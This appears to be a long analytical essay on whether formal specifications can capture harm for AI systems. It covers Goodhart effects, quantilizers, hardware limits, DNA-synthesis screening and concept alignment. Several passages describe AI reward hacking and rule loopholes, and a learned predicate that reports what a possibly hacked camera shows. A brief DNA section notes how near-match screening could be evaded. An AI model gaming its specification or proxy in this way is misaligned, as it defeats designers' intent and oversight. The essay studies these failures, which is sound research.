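A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a question whose answer is certain has an entropy of 0. Pick a case at random. Let O be the truth about whether it is harmful, and V the specification's verdict. H(O) is the uncertainty about O before anyone sees the verdict, and H(O | V) is what remains afterwards. The difference is called mutual information:

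I(O; V) = H(O) − H(O | V).

Young's theorem says that if harm is defined outside the specification, then **I(O; V) < H(O)**. In other words, the verdicts always carry less information than one would need to know in every case whether there was harm. (Young speaks of the information in the specification as a whole. But a fixed text does not vary from case to case, so the formula makes sense only for its verdicts.)

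Mutual information can never exceed H(O), so the only new claim is that it can never equal H(O) either. Young's proof is by contradiction. A perfect specification would lack no information about harm, but the truth about harm is external to the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks.

The proof depends entirely on the inference from "external" to "lacks information", because saying that O contains information the verdicts lack is the same as saying that H(O | V) is greater than zero, which is the conclusion. That inference is not valid in general. The calendar determines which years are leap years, and it is external to any program, yet one line of code gives the right answer for every year. Harm may be different, but showing this requires an argument about harm.

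Young has such arguments, and they are more convincing than the theorem. Chemotherapy may harm one patient and help another. The harm from a biased algorithm may be discovered only years later. People also use the word "harm" for different things, such as physical injury, emotional distress or loss of money. Young measures this variety as "semantic entropy", and conjectures that if it is above zero, no formal system can guarantee alignment with the truth about harm. In support, Young again moves too quickly from the claim that harm has positive entropy to the claim that no specification can capture it. A series of fair coin tosses has high entropy, but an accurate list of the results captures all of it.

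Suppose the theorem is true anyway. How much does the specification miss? Take a case where harm is as likely as not, so that H(O) is 1 bit, and suppose the specification gives the wrong verdict on 1% of harmful cases and 1% of harmless ones. The remaining uncertainty is

h(0.01) = 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits.

The specification carries the other 0.92 bits. With one error in a million instead of one in a hundred, the gap would be about 0.00002 bits and the theorem would still hold, so the theorem shows only that the gap is not zero. Young acknowledges that the framework gives little guidance on how much semantic entropy a particular concept has, and suggests that physical harm may be easier to specify than psychological harm.

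The size of the gap in bits is a poor measure of safety, because a rule that is too strict can leave as large a gap as one that is too permissive. If the specification were changed to reject every harmful case and, wrongly, 2% of the harmless ones, the gap would be about 0.07 bits, nearly as large as before, but no harmful case would get through.

It also doesn't account for severity. The gap is 0.08 bits whether the 1% of harmful cases that a specification accepts are all bruised shins or all deaths.

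Rare harms make the number even more misleading. If someone comes to harm on one trip in 500, H(O) is about 0.02 bits. A specification that accepts every trip leaves a gap of 0.02 bits, a quarter of the gap in the first example, even though it misses every harmful trip. Young's preferred measure, the ratio of I(O; V) to H(O), works better here. It is 0 for this useless specification and 0.92 for the one in the first example. But it is also an average over a fixed collection of cases, and a system that makes plans does not pick its cases at random.

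### How search finds the errors

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains why Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target) applies to the proxies that developers use to train AI systems. A high score on the proxy usually means good quality after a little optimisation, but strong optimisation pushes the system towards unusual outputs, where the score is least reliable.

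Suppose a delivery robot has 10,000 possible plans for a trip, all of which satisfy its specification. Ten of them injure someone, and these ten are also the fastest because they take blind corners at full speed. If the robot picks a plan at random, it injures someone on one trip in 1,000, but if it always picks the fastest plan, it injures someone on every trip.

The same specification and proof apply to both robots, but the second term of the bound, harm despite compliance, is 0.001 for one and 1 for the other.

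Most systems fall between these extremes. Suppose a robot draws N plans at random, allowing repeats, and carries out the fastest one. The robot injures someone if the draw includes any of the ten harmful plans, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N.

| Plans the robot compares | Probability of injury |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| All 10,000, without repeats | 100% |

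Tests on the robot that compares ten plans would give a badly misleading picture of one that compares a thousand.

The example depends on the harmful plans being the fastest. If they were scattered randomly through the ranking, even the maximiser would cause an injury on only one trip in 1,000 on average. There is reason to expect the robot's harmful plans to be among the fastest, since slowing down at corners takes time. Harmful plans should likewise rank near the top whenever the precaution they skip uses something the system is trying to save.

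Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, show that more search can help or hurt. In their mathematical model, the errors in a proxy for quality are random noise, and the proxy's correlation with true quality is ρ. Picking the best of N candidates by this proxy gives ρ times the improvement a perfect measure would give. If ρ is 0.5, the improvement is half as large but still grows with N.

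Their first experiment turned out differently. The task was to find a short program that gives the right outputs for eight inputs, and the proxy was a crude model based only on which instructions a program contained and how long it was. A program picked at random matched about 8% of the outputs. As the proxy chose among more candidates, quality rose until there were about 512, then fell to 10% at 2,048. A judge that ran the programs reached 83%. In a second experiment, with a much larger set of possible programs, quality under a crude proxy levelled off instead of falling. The harm from extra search therefore depends on the domain and the proxy, and the proxy in these experiments was deliberately poor.

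In the worst case, a single error in an AI system's values can be enough to cause disaster. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The system assigns the same values to the first three settings but values the crash at 1. The more power it has to get what it values, the more likely the crash becomes.

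Cross and colleagues prove that this can happen with any finite number of states. If people value some states more than others and regard none as perfect, there is a proxy that is wrong about just one state and leads to the worst outcome under unlimited optimisation. If people regard 100 states as perfect (and the remaining states are not all equally good), a proxy that leads to the worst outcome must be wrong about at least 101. This supports the advice to give a system goals that it can satisfy completely. But the theorem shows only that bad proxies exist. Cross and colleagues stress that they have not shown how likely training is to produce one, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be fairly good.

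Rules that people have written also provide some evidence. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, rebuilt 32 real regulations as they stood before certain known loopholes were closed. They then trained a language model to score well under each one in a simulation. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, and plans that broke a rule already in force earned nothing. It still found strategies matching 61% of the later corrections. The same model without this training found 54% when it generated as many plans in one go, so training added only seven percentage points. The model may also have already read about some of these loopholes, since they are publicly documented. Even so, the experiment shows that a search for high scores readily finds plans that comply with a rule but defeat its purpose.

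One response is to limit the search. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced a proposal by Jessica Taylor for "quantilizers", which choose at random from a top fraction q of the options instead of picking the best-scoring one. If the delivery robot chose at random among the fastest 10% of its plans, 10 of those 1,000 plans would injure someone, a risk of 1% per trip. With the fastest 1%, the risk would be 10%. In general, a quantilizer picks any given plan at most 1/q times as often as a random choice would, so the risk is at most 0.001/q.

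Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. Systems trained to maximise the score gamed it in all three, and quantilizers achieved more of what the designer wanted. But a quantilizer was clearly better on only one task than a system that imitated human demonstrations.

A time limit can work in a similar way. If 8,000 of the 10,000 plans deliver within 40 minutes and the robot picks one of those at random, the risk is 10/8,000, or about 0.13%. Both methods require most of the ordinary plans to be safe, and both give up some speed, which a company may not want to do if its competitors use maximisers.

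### Whether there is a fixed target

All these calculations assume there is a fact about which plans harm someone. Großmann (2026) questions this in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. "What people intended" can mean their explicit instruction, their broader goal, the consequence they expected or an outcome they would have endorsed. Because nobody can observe an intention directly, it is easy after an accident to pick whichever meaning makes the outcome "unintended", so almost any bad result can count as misalignment.

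People also disagree with each other and change their minds. Researchers who tried to remove bias from a language model's word associations, for example, needed someone to judge which associations were stereotypes. They cut the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". AI systems may even change the standard by which people judge them. If pedestrians get used to robots speeding silently round corners, they may stop describing a fright as harm, and the measured rate of harm would fall even though the robots had not changed.

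The delivery company could test how far the claim about intentions holds. Before the robots go into service, it could describe 200 possible trips to a panel of 100 people and record who calls each one harmful. In one of these trips, a robot startles someone into the path of a bicycle. If 95 people call that harm, then people had a fairly definite standard before any accident, though nobody had written it into the specification. An even split would mean they had no shared standard for that case. After a real accident, the company could give the same description to two new panels and tell only one what happened. The difference between their answers would show how much hindsight contributes.

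I expect near-agreement on many of the trips and a split on some, including borderline ones. Großmann recommends something close to the first part of this test. In negligence law, courts judge an action by what people could have known at the time, and Großmann wants alignment judged the same way, against a target fixed beforehand. A written specification is such a target, so the worry about hindsight is partly an argument for writing specifications and for recording people's verdicts on test cases alongside them.

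Großmann's argument also conflicts with Young's theorem, which treats the truth about harm as a fixed function with a definite answer for every case. If a case has no definite answer, a specification cannot get it wrong. A critic can use Young's argument for some cases and Großmann's for others, but not both for the same case.

The disagreement between people and the drift over time are harder to answer. A specification that fitted people's verdicts well in 2026 may fit them badly in 2036. *The Specification Trap* (2025) attributes this kind of failure to closure, meaning that developers set a specification once and stop revising it. It does not conclude that specifications are useless. The delivery company could convene a new panel every year and update its rules and the proof when the verdicts shift.

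## The case for specifications that avoid human concepts

A specification that contains a human concept can be kept current by revising it every year. Adam Chlipala, who specialises in making formal verification practical for realistic systems, would rather leave people out of the top-level specification altogether. His main reason is that complex specifications are the biggest risk to a verified system, and a specification of human values would be extremely complex. He compares people to a legacy system, an old program that engineers have to work with although it wasn't written to be easy to understand, because human values didn't evolve to be readable by a computer.

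A complex specification also makes the code and the proof more complex. If it contains N separate concerns and any two can interact, the proof may have to deal with N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which grows roughly as N². That is 45 pairs for a delivery robot with 10 rules and 780 for one with 40. For example, a robot that backs away from a pedestrian to keep its distance may end up blocking a wheelchair ramp. Good design keeps many rules from interacting, so a real proof may need far fewer cases. The argument also favours short specifications whether or not they mention people. A rule that looks like a single concern, such as "Do not harm bystanders", can become several once "harm" is defined.

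### How a larger proof can remove a specification

In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, Chlipala argues that verifying more of a system can leave fewer specifications to get right. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, which a processor then carries out. Each of these layers relies on a specification of the next. One such specification, the definition of the programming language, can fill a book even if the program's own specification fits on one page.

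Suppose a program tries to read the 101st element of a list of 100. The proof about the program assumes that such a read returns a harmless default value. The proof about the compiler assumes that correct programs never do this, so it lets the compiler handle the case in any way, even by deleting safety checks. Each proof is valid, but the combination is unsafe. If engineers instead try to prove a single theorem about the program, compiler and processor together, the proof fails because the two assumptions conflict. If the proof succeeds despite a mistake in the language definition, the theorem is still true. The definition is therefore no longer part of the trusted base. Only the top specification, which describes what the whole system does, and the bottom one, which describes the hardware, still have to be right.

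Chlipala's own projects include a lightbulb controller with one proof covering all its digital parts, and verified software for a garage-door opener that responds only to the holder of a certain private key. The key is meant to ensure that only the garage's owner can open the door, but the system can't check who is using it. If a thief copies the key, the door opens and the system still meets its specification. Verifying more of the underlying layers would not reveal this problem.

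Companies are now verifying whole stacks of software and hardware. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Fonseca describes how an AI agent from the company Harmonic fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, then proved a faster version equivalent to the original. The original program serves as the specification, so nobody has to define a new concept. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about such work but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that verified systems can still have bugs.

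Chlipala's best example of doing without a concept is memory safety. A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells, and in the language C, a faulty part of a program can overwrite cells that belong to another part. Programmers agree that C is not memory-safe and that Rust is, but they find the property hard to define in general. Chlipala thinks its real value is that it lets people reason about each part of a program separately. In a banking program with two parts, this could work as follows:

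1. One proof shows that the first part keeps the balance equal to deposits minus withdrawals.
2. Another shows that the second part prints the customer's name correctly.
3. A third combines these results and shows that every bank statement has the right name and the right balance.
4. If the printing code could overwrite the balance, the combined theorem would be false, so no proof of it could exist.

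The third proof therefore gives the programmers what they wanted from memory safety here, although the specification never mentions it. But the proof covers only what the theorem mentions. If the printing code also copied another customer's password into a log file, every statement would still be correct. Chlipala acknowledges that the inner layers may have flaws that the top theorem doesn't cover.

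It is hard to see how this would work for harm. Programmers want memory safety because it leads to correct results, which they can specify separately. But people want to avoid injury for its own sake, and there is no obvious larger goal that could be specified without human concepts and whose proof would rule out injury.

### A specification without people

In *An Anthropic Principle for Formulations of AI Alignment*, Chlipala proposes a top-level specification that avoids human concepts. The individuals whose interests an AI system should respect are the largest units in a neighbourhood that are capable of "well-integrated, internally well-aligned computation past a certain scale". The minimum scale excludes single cells. Choosing the largest units avoids counting the two halves of a brain as separate individuals. Companies are not integrated enough to qualify, because their employees keep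 pursuing their own aims.

To set the minimum, Chlipala reasons that any society working on AI alignment must have enough computing power to think about the problem but not yet have AI that rapidly improves itself. He suspects this period is short, perhaps a thousand years, so individuals in any such society should have roughly the same capacity. A minimum based on that capacity would pick out people today and intelligent aliens at a similar stage. Chlipala considers this an advantage, since a specification written 150 years ago might have protected only its writers' own race.

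Chlipala also admits that the rule might exclude young children, whose brains are still developing, and include a supercomputer. By his figures, a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations per second and the Frontier supercomputer about 10^18, so any minimum low enough to include a person would also include Frontier. The integration test may not exclude Frontier either, because all its parts work on one owner's tasks. To include children, he suggests lowering the minimum or counting a child's expected development, but both changes would make it easier for computers to qualify.

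The rule determines who matters but leaves open how to treat them. Chlipala suggests, among other things, noninterference, measured by how much an AI system disturbs statistical patterns in the individuals it has identified. A life-saving operation might disturb these patterns a lot, while a small theft from a bank account would barely disturb them. Someone would have to adjust the measure until it matched people's judgement. Chlipala already uses human judgement in this way when he requires that the rule, applied today, pick out people. But a few easy judgements may be enough, and making them would be far less work than defining human values.

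In *Paperclips Can't Fight Back*, Chlipala argues that an AI system's exact goal may matter less than people fear. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would have to protect them from unforeseen threats across vast distances, since paperclips can't defend themselves. Signals between stars take years, so the system would need intelligent agents near the paperclips, and these agents would diverge as they adapted to local conditions. The same reasoning applies to many other goals.

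But none of these agents has to be human, and Chlipala accepts that designers would still have to add some special deference to human-like intelligence. When a reader objected that the agents might live in constant torment, Chlipala asked for a rigorous definition of torment that doesn't depend on analogies with human brains. The request is reasonable, but without such a definition the specification can't rule out an outcome most people would consider terrible.

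### Rules that are stricter than necessary

Engineers can also avoid defining a human concept by using a conservative rule, which is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Let H again be the human concept, "a trip that harms no bystander", and S the specification. S is conservative if every trip that satisfies S also satisfies H. The second term of the bound, P(S satisfied and H violated), is then zero, which leaves

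**P(H violated) ≤ P(S violated).**

A proof about S now limits the total risk of harm, even though nobody has defined harm. People still have to judge whether S is conservative, but that can be much easier than saying exactly where harm begins. Two people who disagree about whether a fright counts as harm can agree that a robot locked in an empty depot won't frighten any bystanders.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the rule that a car must never hit a pedestrian. This is a system-level specification because it applies to the whole vehicle rather than its cameras. A more conservative rule, "The car never touches a solid object while moving", doesn't need the word "pedestrian". If the car brakes for every solid object, mistaking a person for a postbox does no harm.

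This rule would make the car very slow. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second for every second of braking. From 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h, it stops within 15 metres, which is fine for an object standing in the road. But a person one metre from the car's path, walking at 1.5 metres per second, reaches it in 0.67 seconds. A car that can't tell people from posts has to assume that any post might move into its path just as quickly. After the reaction time, only 0.17 seconds remain for braking, enough to stop from about 0.8 metres per second, so the car would have to pass every post that close at about 3 km/h. To go faster, it must tell posts from people, and mistaking a person for a post could kill someone.

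Chlipala's *Codesign for Legibility to AI and Everyone Else* suggests changing the road so that in some places it resembles a subway tunnel, with walls that keep people out. A self-driving car can then go faster, and the proof needs no concept of a pedestrian. Website owners did something similar when they added interfaces for programs, which no longer had to interpret pages laid out for people. Separating machines from people could work well on motorways and in warehouses, but it is less useful for a delivery robot, which has to meet a customer at the door.

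### Rules that hardware enforces

Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce such rules. They define a provably compliant system as any combination of hardware, software and social arrangements that provably meets a formal specification. Before a device acts, secure hardware checks a proof or a cryptographic signature, and the device does nothing if the check fails.

Limits on place and time suit this design because a device can measure both. A geofenced chip would run only inside a set area. A time-limited chip would stop after, say, 720 hours unless its owner got a new signed permit. Neither rule uses the concept of harm, and both apply regardless of the goals of the AI system on the chip. But anyone who can feed the geofenced chip a false position can run it anywhere. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore list provably valid sensors among the unsolved research problems, and suggest checking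 several sensors against each other.

These limits also don't control what an AI system does within them. It could help with a cyberattack from the permitted building during the permitted hours. Someone has to decide which buildings and how many hours are acceptable, and that depends on what they think the system might do. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose higher-level rules that govern how people create and change the lower ones, and suggest that the highest might encode "basic human values". If so, the highest rules would use the human concepts that the lower ones avoid.

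*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes hardware limits on a robot's speed, force and reach that work independently of its software. A circuit breaker, for example, trips at a certain current whatever the software is doing. Similarly, a mechanical governor might keep a delivery robot below 1.5 metres per second. In the earlier example, 10 of the robot's 10,000 plans injured someone because they took blind corners at full speed. If those plans need more than 1.5 metres per second, the robot can no longer carry them out, however many plans it compares.

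Physically limiting a robot's speed is a good answer to the worry that powerful search will find the errors in a specification, at least for harms that need speed or force. But a slow robot can still block a wheelchair ramp, and the governor slows it down on empty pavements too. Someone also has to choose a limit of 1.5 metres per second over 1 or 2, which means judging how much risk of injury is acceptable. Young presents physical limits as a backstop for software designed to behave well, not as a replacement for it.

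### A DNA synthesiser that refuses listed sequences

Tegmark and Omohundro also want to control DNA synthesisers. One simple rule would be that the machine builds an order only if it contains no sequence from a forbidden list. This rule can be exact because DNA is in effect a text in four letters. A short program can check each order, and proving the program correct should be easy. The word "dangerous" doesn't appear in the specification, but experts have to decide which sequences are dangerous when they write the list.

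They face the same question when a buyer changes a few letters. A listed sequence of 1,000 letters has 3,000 variants that differ in one letter and about 4.5 million that differ in two. Many of these would work just as well, because different groups of three letters can code for the same building block of a protein. The machine therefore has to refuse near matches. If it refuses only orders that are at least 99% identical to a listed sequence, eleven changes are enough to get past it. If it refuses everything more than 90% identical, it may also block harmless relatives of a dangerous virus. Whoever sets the percentage therefore has to decide how similar to a listed sequence an order must be to count as dangerous.

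A buyer might also order a sequence in pieces and join them later. To catch this, the machine could look for short stretches that match the list. Suppose the list contains 10 million different stretches of the chosen length. With stretches of 20 letters, a harmless order of 1,000 random letters has about a 1% chance of matching one by accident. With 15 letters, it would match about nine on average, so the machine would refuse nearly every order of that length. Vaccine researchers may need sequences on the list. An exemption for legitimate research would require someone to decide who qualifies and issue permits, and the machine could check only the permit.

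Suppose the machine receives a million orders a year, 100 of them for dangerous sequences, and the list covers 90 of those. The proof shows that the machine never builds a listed sequence, so the first term of the bound is zero. The second term is 10 in a million, compared with 100 in a million without the list, which is a large improvement for such a simple rule. But people who want to cause harm can find out what the machine refuses and order something else. If all 100 dangerous orders are for unlisted sequences, the risk returns to 100 in a million, even though the proof is still correct. Tegmark and Omohundro also want AI systems that design biological molecules to produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans". That would cover unlisted sequences, but the theorem would again depend on a human concept.

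The conservative alternative is to build only sequences that somebody has approved, as in Omohundro's proposal for signed sequences. The machine then refuses unknown dangers, but it also refuses every harmless new sequence until an expert has decided whether it is dangerous. If 1% of the million orders are new and each review takes a day, the reviews take 10,000 working days a year, the work of about 45 full-time experts.

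## The case for first matching human and machine concepts

The DNA synthesiser needs those experts because nobody would trust a machine's own concept of "dangerous". The fourth position is to work first on making such concepts match people's. If an AI system sorted cases into dangerous and harmless as people do, a specification could use the system's concept directly, as a learned predicate (a trained model that decides whether a concept applies). This approach aims to reduce the second term of the bound, which covers cases where a system complies with its specification and someone still gets hurt.

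Human and machine concepts might have to be matched before values, as a simple example shows. An adult pours the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. A young child thinks the tall glass has more in it and objects. Both want a fair split and both watched the pouring, but the child doesn't yet have the concept of volume. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems are often in this situation. They mention an image classifier that had learned to label snowy backgrounds "wolf", and a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian because it had no concept of someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk. A proof that the car never hits anything it classifies as a pedestrian might have been valid despite that death.

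### Learning the wrong values from correct observations

Since people can't list everything they value, researchers have tried to infer values from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches someone act and works out which reward function would make those actions sensible. If ζ is the observed path and R a candidate reward function, Bayes' rule gives

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R).

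P(ζ | R) is the probability that someone with reward function R would take the path ζ. To calculate it, the observer needs a model T of what each action leads to. Standard methods assume that the person plans with the true T.

People often plan with something simpler. Someone may stand in a bike lane because they don't know what it is, and an observer who assumes they do know will conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them. In an earlier paper, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, propose inferring the person's simplified model, T̃, together with the reward function:

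P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

Their main example is Alice, who wants coffee and can get it at a bakery or a fast-food place. Some of the buildings in between are unlocked, and she could cut through them if she knew that. Suppose she takes three walks. On the first, she can reach the bakery by the street. On the other two, the bakery is in a closed courtyard behind an unlocked building. Suppose also, with invented probabilities, that she goes to her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places, and always goes to the fast-food place when she thinks she can reach only that one. The observer sees her go to the bakery on the first walk and to the fast-food place on the other two.

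| Alice prefers | Knows about unlocked buildings | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Fast food | No | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

Two observers can calculate correctly from the same observations and reach different conclusions about what Alice prefers. A standard observer, who considers only the first two rows, concludes with 95% confidence that she prefers fast food. An observer who starts by treating all four rows as equally likely concludes with 91% confidence that she prefers the bakery.

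Most of the evidence here comes from the first walk, because Alice's knowledge of the buildings makes no difference there. If the bakery had been in the courtyard all three times and she had gone for fast food each time, the standard observer would be 99.99% sure that she prefers fast food. The joint observer would be only 65% sure, which is reasonable given how little those walks reveal.

Rane and colleagues tested both methods on simulated walkers in three mazes. Some of the square blocks in the mazes have lighter patches, called notches, that a walker can pass through, like the unlocked buildings. In the hardest scenario, the walker prefers the nearer goal but ignores the notches, so it reaches that goal in only one of the three mazes. The standard method confidently picked the wrong goal, while the joint method picked the right one. When the walkers understood the notches, the two methods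 did about equally well.

The paper also gives a bound on the damage. Take two learners, one that allows for the person's simplified model and one that doesn't, and compare how well each would then do on the real task. The gap is at most

γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁,

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on later rewards, |R|max is the largest reward, and the last factor is the greatest difference between the true and simplified models over all situations and actions. Let γ be 0.9 and let rewards lie between −1 and 1. If the person is wrong by one percentage point about where a step leads, the last factor is 0.02 and the gap is at most 1.8. If the person takes an open passage for a wall, the last factor is 2 and the limit is 180. But total reward can only range from −10 to 10 in this example, so the gap could never exceed 20 anyway. For a mistake like Alice's, the formula therefore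 rules nothing out, and the simulation is better evidence that the problem occurs.

### How people did on the same task

In an experiment from the same paper, 100 participants watched replays of the walks. They judged, true or false, whether each walker realised that notches are passable and whether it preferred the pink goal to the yellow one. In the hardest scenario, 70% identified the preferred goal correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Across the four scenarios, people's answers about preferences correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and 0.757 with the standard method's.

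A correlation over four points is weak evidence. The instructions also told participants that notches can be hard to see, and that everyone picks their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. So the experiment shows that most people can allow for a misunderstanding once they know which one to look for, but not how they would find one nobody had mentioned.

The joint method has the same limit, because someone still has to think of the relevant concepts in advance, much as whoever writes a specification has to think of the relevant harms. The method's designers gave it the one misunderstanding that mattered, and they acknowledge that real settings have countless more features. If Alice wrongly believes that the bakery closes at noon, and the observer's list of possible misunderstandings covers only which buildings are unlocked, the observer may misread her again.

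### Two models of the same world

In Alice's case, the observer's model of the town contains everything in hers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has formalised a harder case, in which the person and the AI system divide the world into different things.

In Christiano's setup, the person and the AI system each have a world model with three parts: a set of possible histories of the world, a probability for each history, and a rule for what a camera would record in it. Even if the two models give nearly the same probability to every video, the histories behind the videos can differ. The person's histories might contain rigid objects, while the AI system's contain small parts that gradually join or separate.

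"How many objects are in the bag?" has a clear answer in the person's model. To answer it from the AI system's model, one needs a translation, c, that turns each of the AI system's histories into one of the person's. The intended procedure has three steps:

1. Infer from the video what is happening, in the AI system's terms.
2. Apply c to get a history in the person's terms.
3. Read off the answer.

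Suppose the bag holds three biscuits, and one is cracked so that only 30% of its cross-section is intact. If c counts two parts as one object only when at least half the cross-section is intact, there are four objects in the bag. If 10% is enough, there are three. Both versions of c give the same count for every bag of whole or fully broken biscuits, so no number of such examples will show which version is right.

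Christiano worries more about a shortcut that doesn't need c. The AI system could predict the video and then answer as a person would after watching it. This gives the right answer whenever the video is accurate, so training on accurate videos can't separate the shortcut from the intended procedure. Christiano tentatively suggests that training may favour the shortcut if c is complicated. But if someone hacks the camera to show a cat in an empty room, a system using the shortcut will answer that there is a cat, even if its own model includes the hack. Similarly, a delivery robot whose learned predicate for "hurt" worked this way would satisfy its specification even if it knocked someone over just out of view.

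He is more optimistic about things people have no concept of. A person who has never heard of bacteria can still notice that Alice is coughing, and events people can't understand matter mainly through effects they can understand. If so, a specification may not need to mention bacteria, provided the world model predicts the cough and the translation of "ill" is correct.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

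How hard it is to find c depends on how different the two sets of concepts are. John Wentworth, who also works on alignment, thinks they may be quite similar. His natural abstraction hypothesis makes three claims:

- For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system.
- These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Many different kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same ones.

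A gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on its angle of rotation. Similarly, the position of each cell in a tree makes no difference to someone across the field. A learner with limited memory benefits from keeping summary information, such as the gear's angle, and discarding the other details.

Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* points out that in many neural networks trained only to predict their data, a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, responds to trees. He gave about a 70% chance that systems trained to predict would end up with a similarly simple representation of human values. (He later explained that he meant the things people care about, and raised the figure to at least 85%, but was less sure about values themselves.) He gave only about a 10% chance that this would lead to aligned AI without further ideas. Someone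 would still have to find the concept in the network and make the system use it. Feedback from people is only a proxy for what they want, and a good enough learner may learn the proxy instead.

Trees are an easy case, though, because what counts as a tree depends mostly on the trees themselves. Concepts such as justice and harm may depend heavily on human instincts and history, which an AI system doesn't share.

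*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when one agent can be sure that its concept will translate into another's. Suppose a person and an AI system make the same predictions about two observations, such as the molecular states of two distant parts of a gas. Each explains the connection between the observations by a hidden quantity. Once that quantity is known, neither observation gives any further information about the other. The person can guarantee that their quantity is a function of the AI system's, whatever that is, exactly when each observation alone determines the person's quantity. Temperature very nearly meets this condition, because one can measure it in either part of the gas.

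The two observations share information only through the AI system's hidden quantity. If each observation alone determines the temperature, the temperature is part of what they share, so the AI system's quantity must determine it too. Conversely, the AI system might use either the first observation or the second as its hidden quantity. A concept that translates in both cases must be recoverable from each observation alone.

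A broken leg plausibly meets the condition, since it shows up both on an X-ray and in the way someone walks. A moment of fright leaves fewer traces, and it may not follow from any of them whether the fright counts as harm. Wentworth and Lorell note that such shared quantities don't always exist, and that agents still have to work out which words refer to them.

The theorem also holds approximately, but then it limits only the average error. In one of the paper's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The two batches nearly always give the same result. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result, compared with 1 bit for a complete toss-up. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins whose chance of heads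 is within about 0.03 of one half, which are roughly 6% of all coins if every bias is equally likely. Knowing the bias of a nearly fair coin barely helps predict which side will come up more often. A small average error in translating "harm" could likewise come from large errors in borderline cases.

### Evidence that AI models converge

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether they arrange the same inputs in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, these arrangements converge on a shared picture of reality, even between image models and text models.

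*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the evidence came from the way researchers measured similarity. Networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers score higher on common measures, even when the inputs are unrelated. Networks with more layers also score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the paired inputs, so that a photo of a dog might go with a caption about a car, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

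After this correction, most of the convergence in overall arrangement disappeared, but agreement about neighbours remained. Inputs close together in one model still tend to be close together in another. With 1,001 inputs and the ten nearest neighbours of each, chance alone would give an overlap of 1%. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that some larger-scale structure also survives the correction and generally grows stronger in more capable models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains that the results conflict because some measures demand much more agreement than others. The original hypothesis requires one of the strongest kinds of agreement, but the main evidence for it, overlap between neighbours, shows only one of the weakest kinds. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but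 adds that there is no consensus on what models are converging towards.

A specification depends on where a concept's boundary lies, so it isn't enough for two models to place the same cases close together. Both may place "startled into the road" close to "pushed into the road" and still differ on whether the first counts as harm.

Similar arrangements can also lead to different answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The score averaged 0.875 in the layers before a model settles on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. Models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830), although mathematics problems showed the opposite pattern. Untrained networks with random settings scored 0.864, higher than trained ones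 in the same comparison, so a high score may have little to do with what the models learned. All 16 were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

### Evidence that they converge on human concepts

Models could agree with each other and still disagree with people. For everyday objects, their match with people is fair. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) grouped 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments by their representations in more than 40 language models. The groups matched the 34 human categories with a score of about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models did much worse on typicality, which is how good an example of its category people consider an item to be. People consider an orange a more typical fruit than a squash, for instance. For most models, the correlation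 with human typicality ratings was below 0.2. This is a concern for "harm" because a specification is most likely to miss less typical examples, such as the startled pedestrian.

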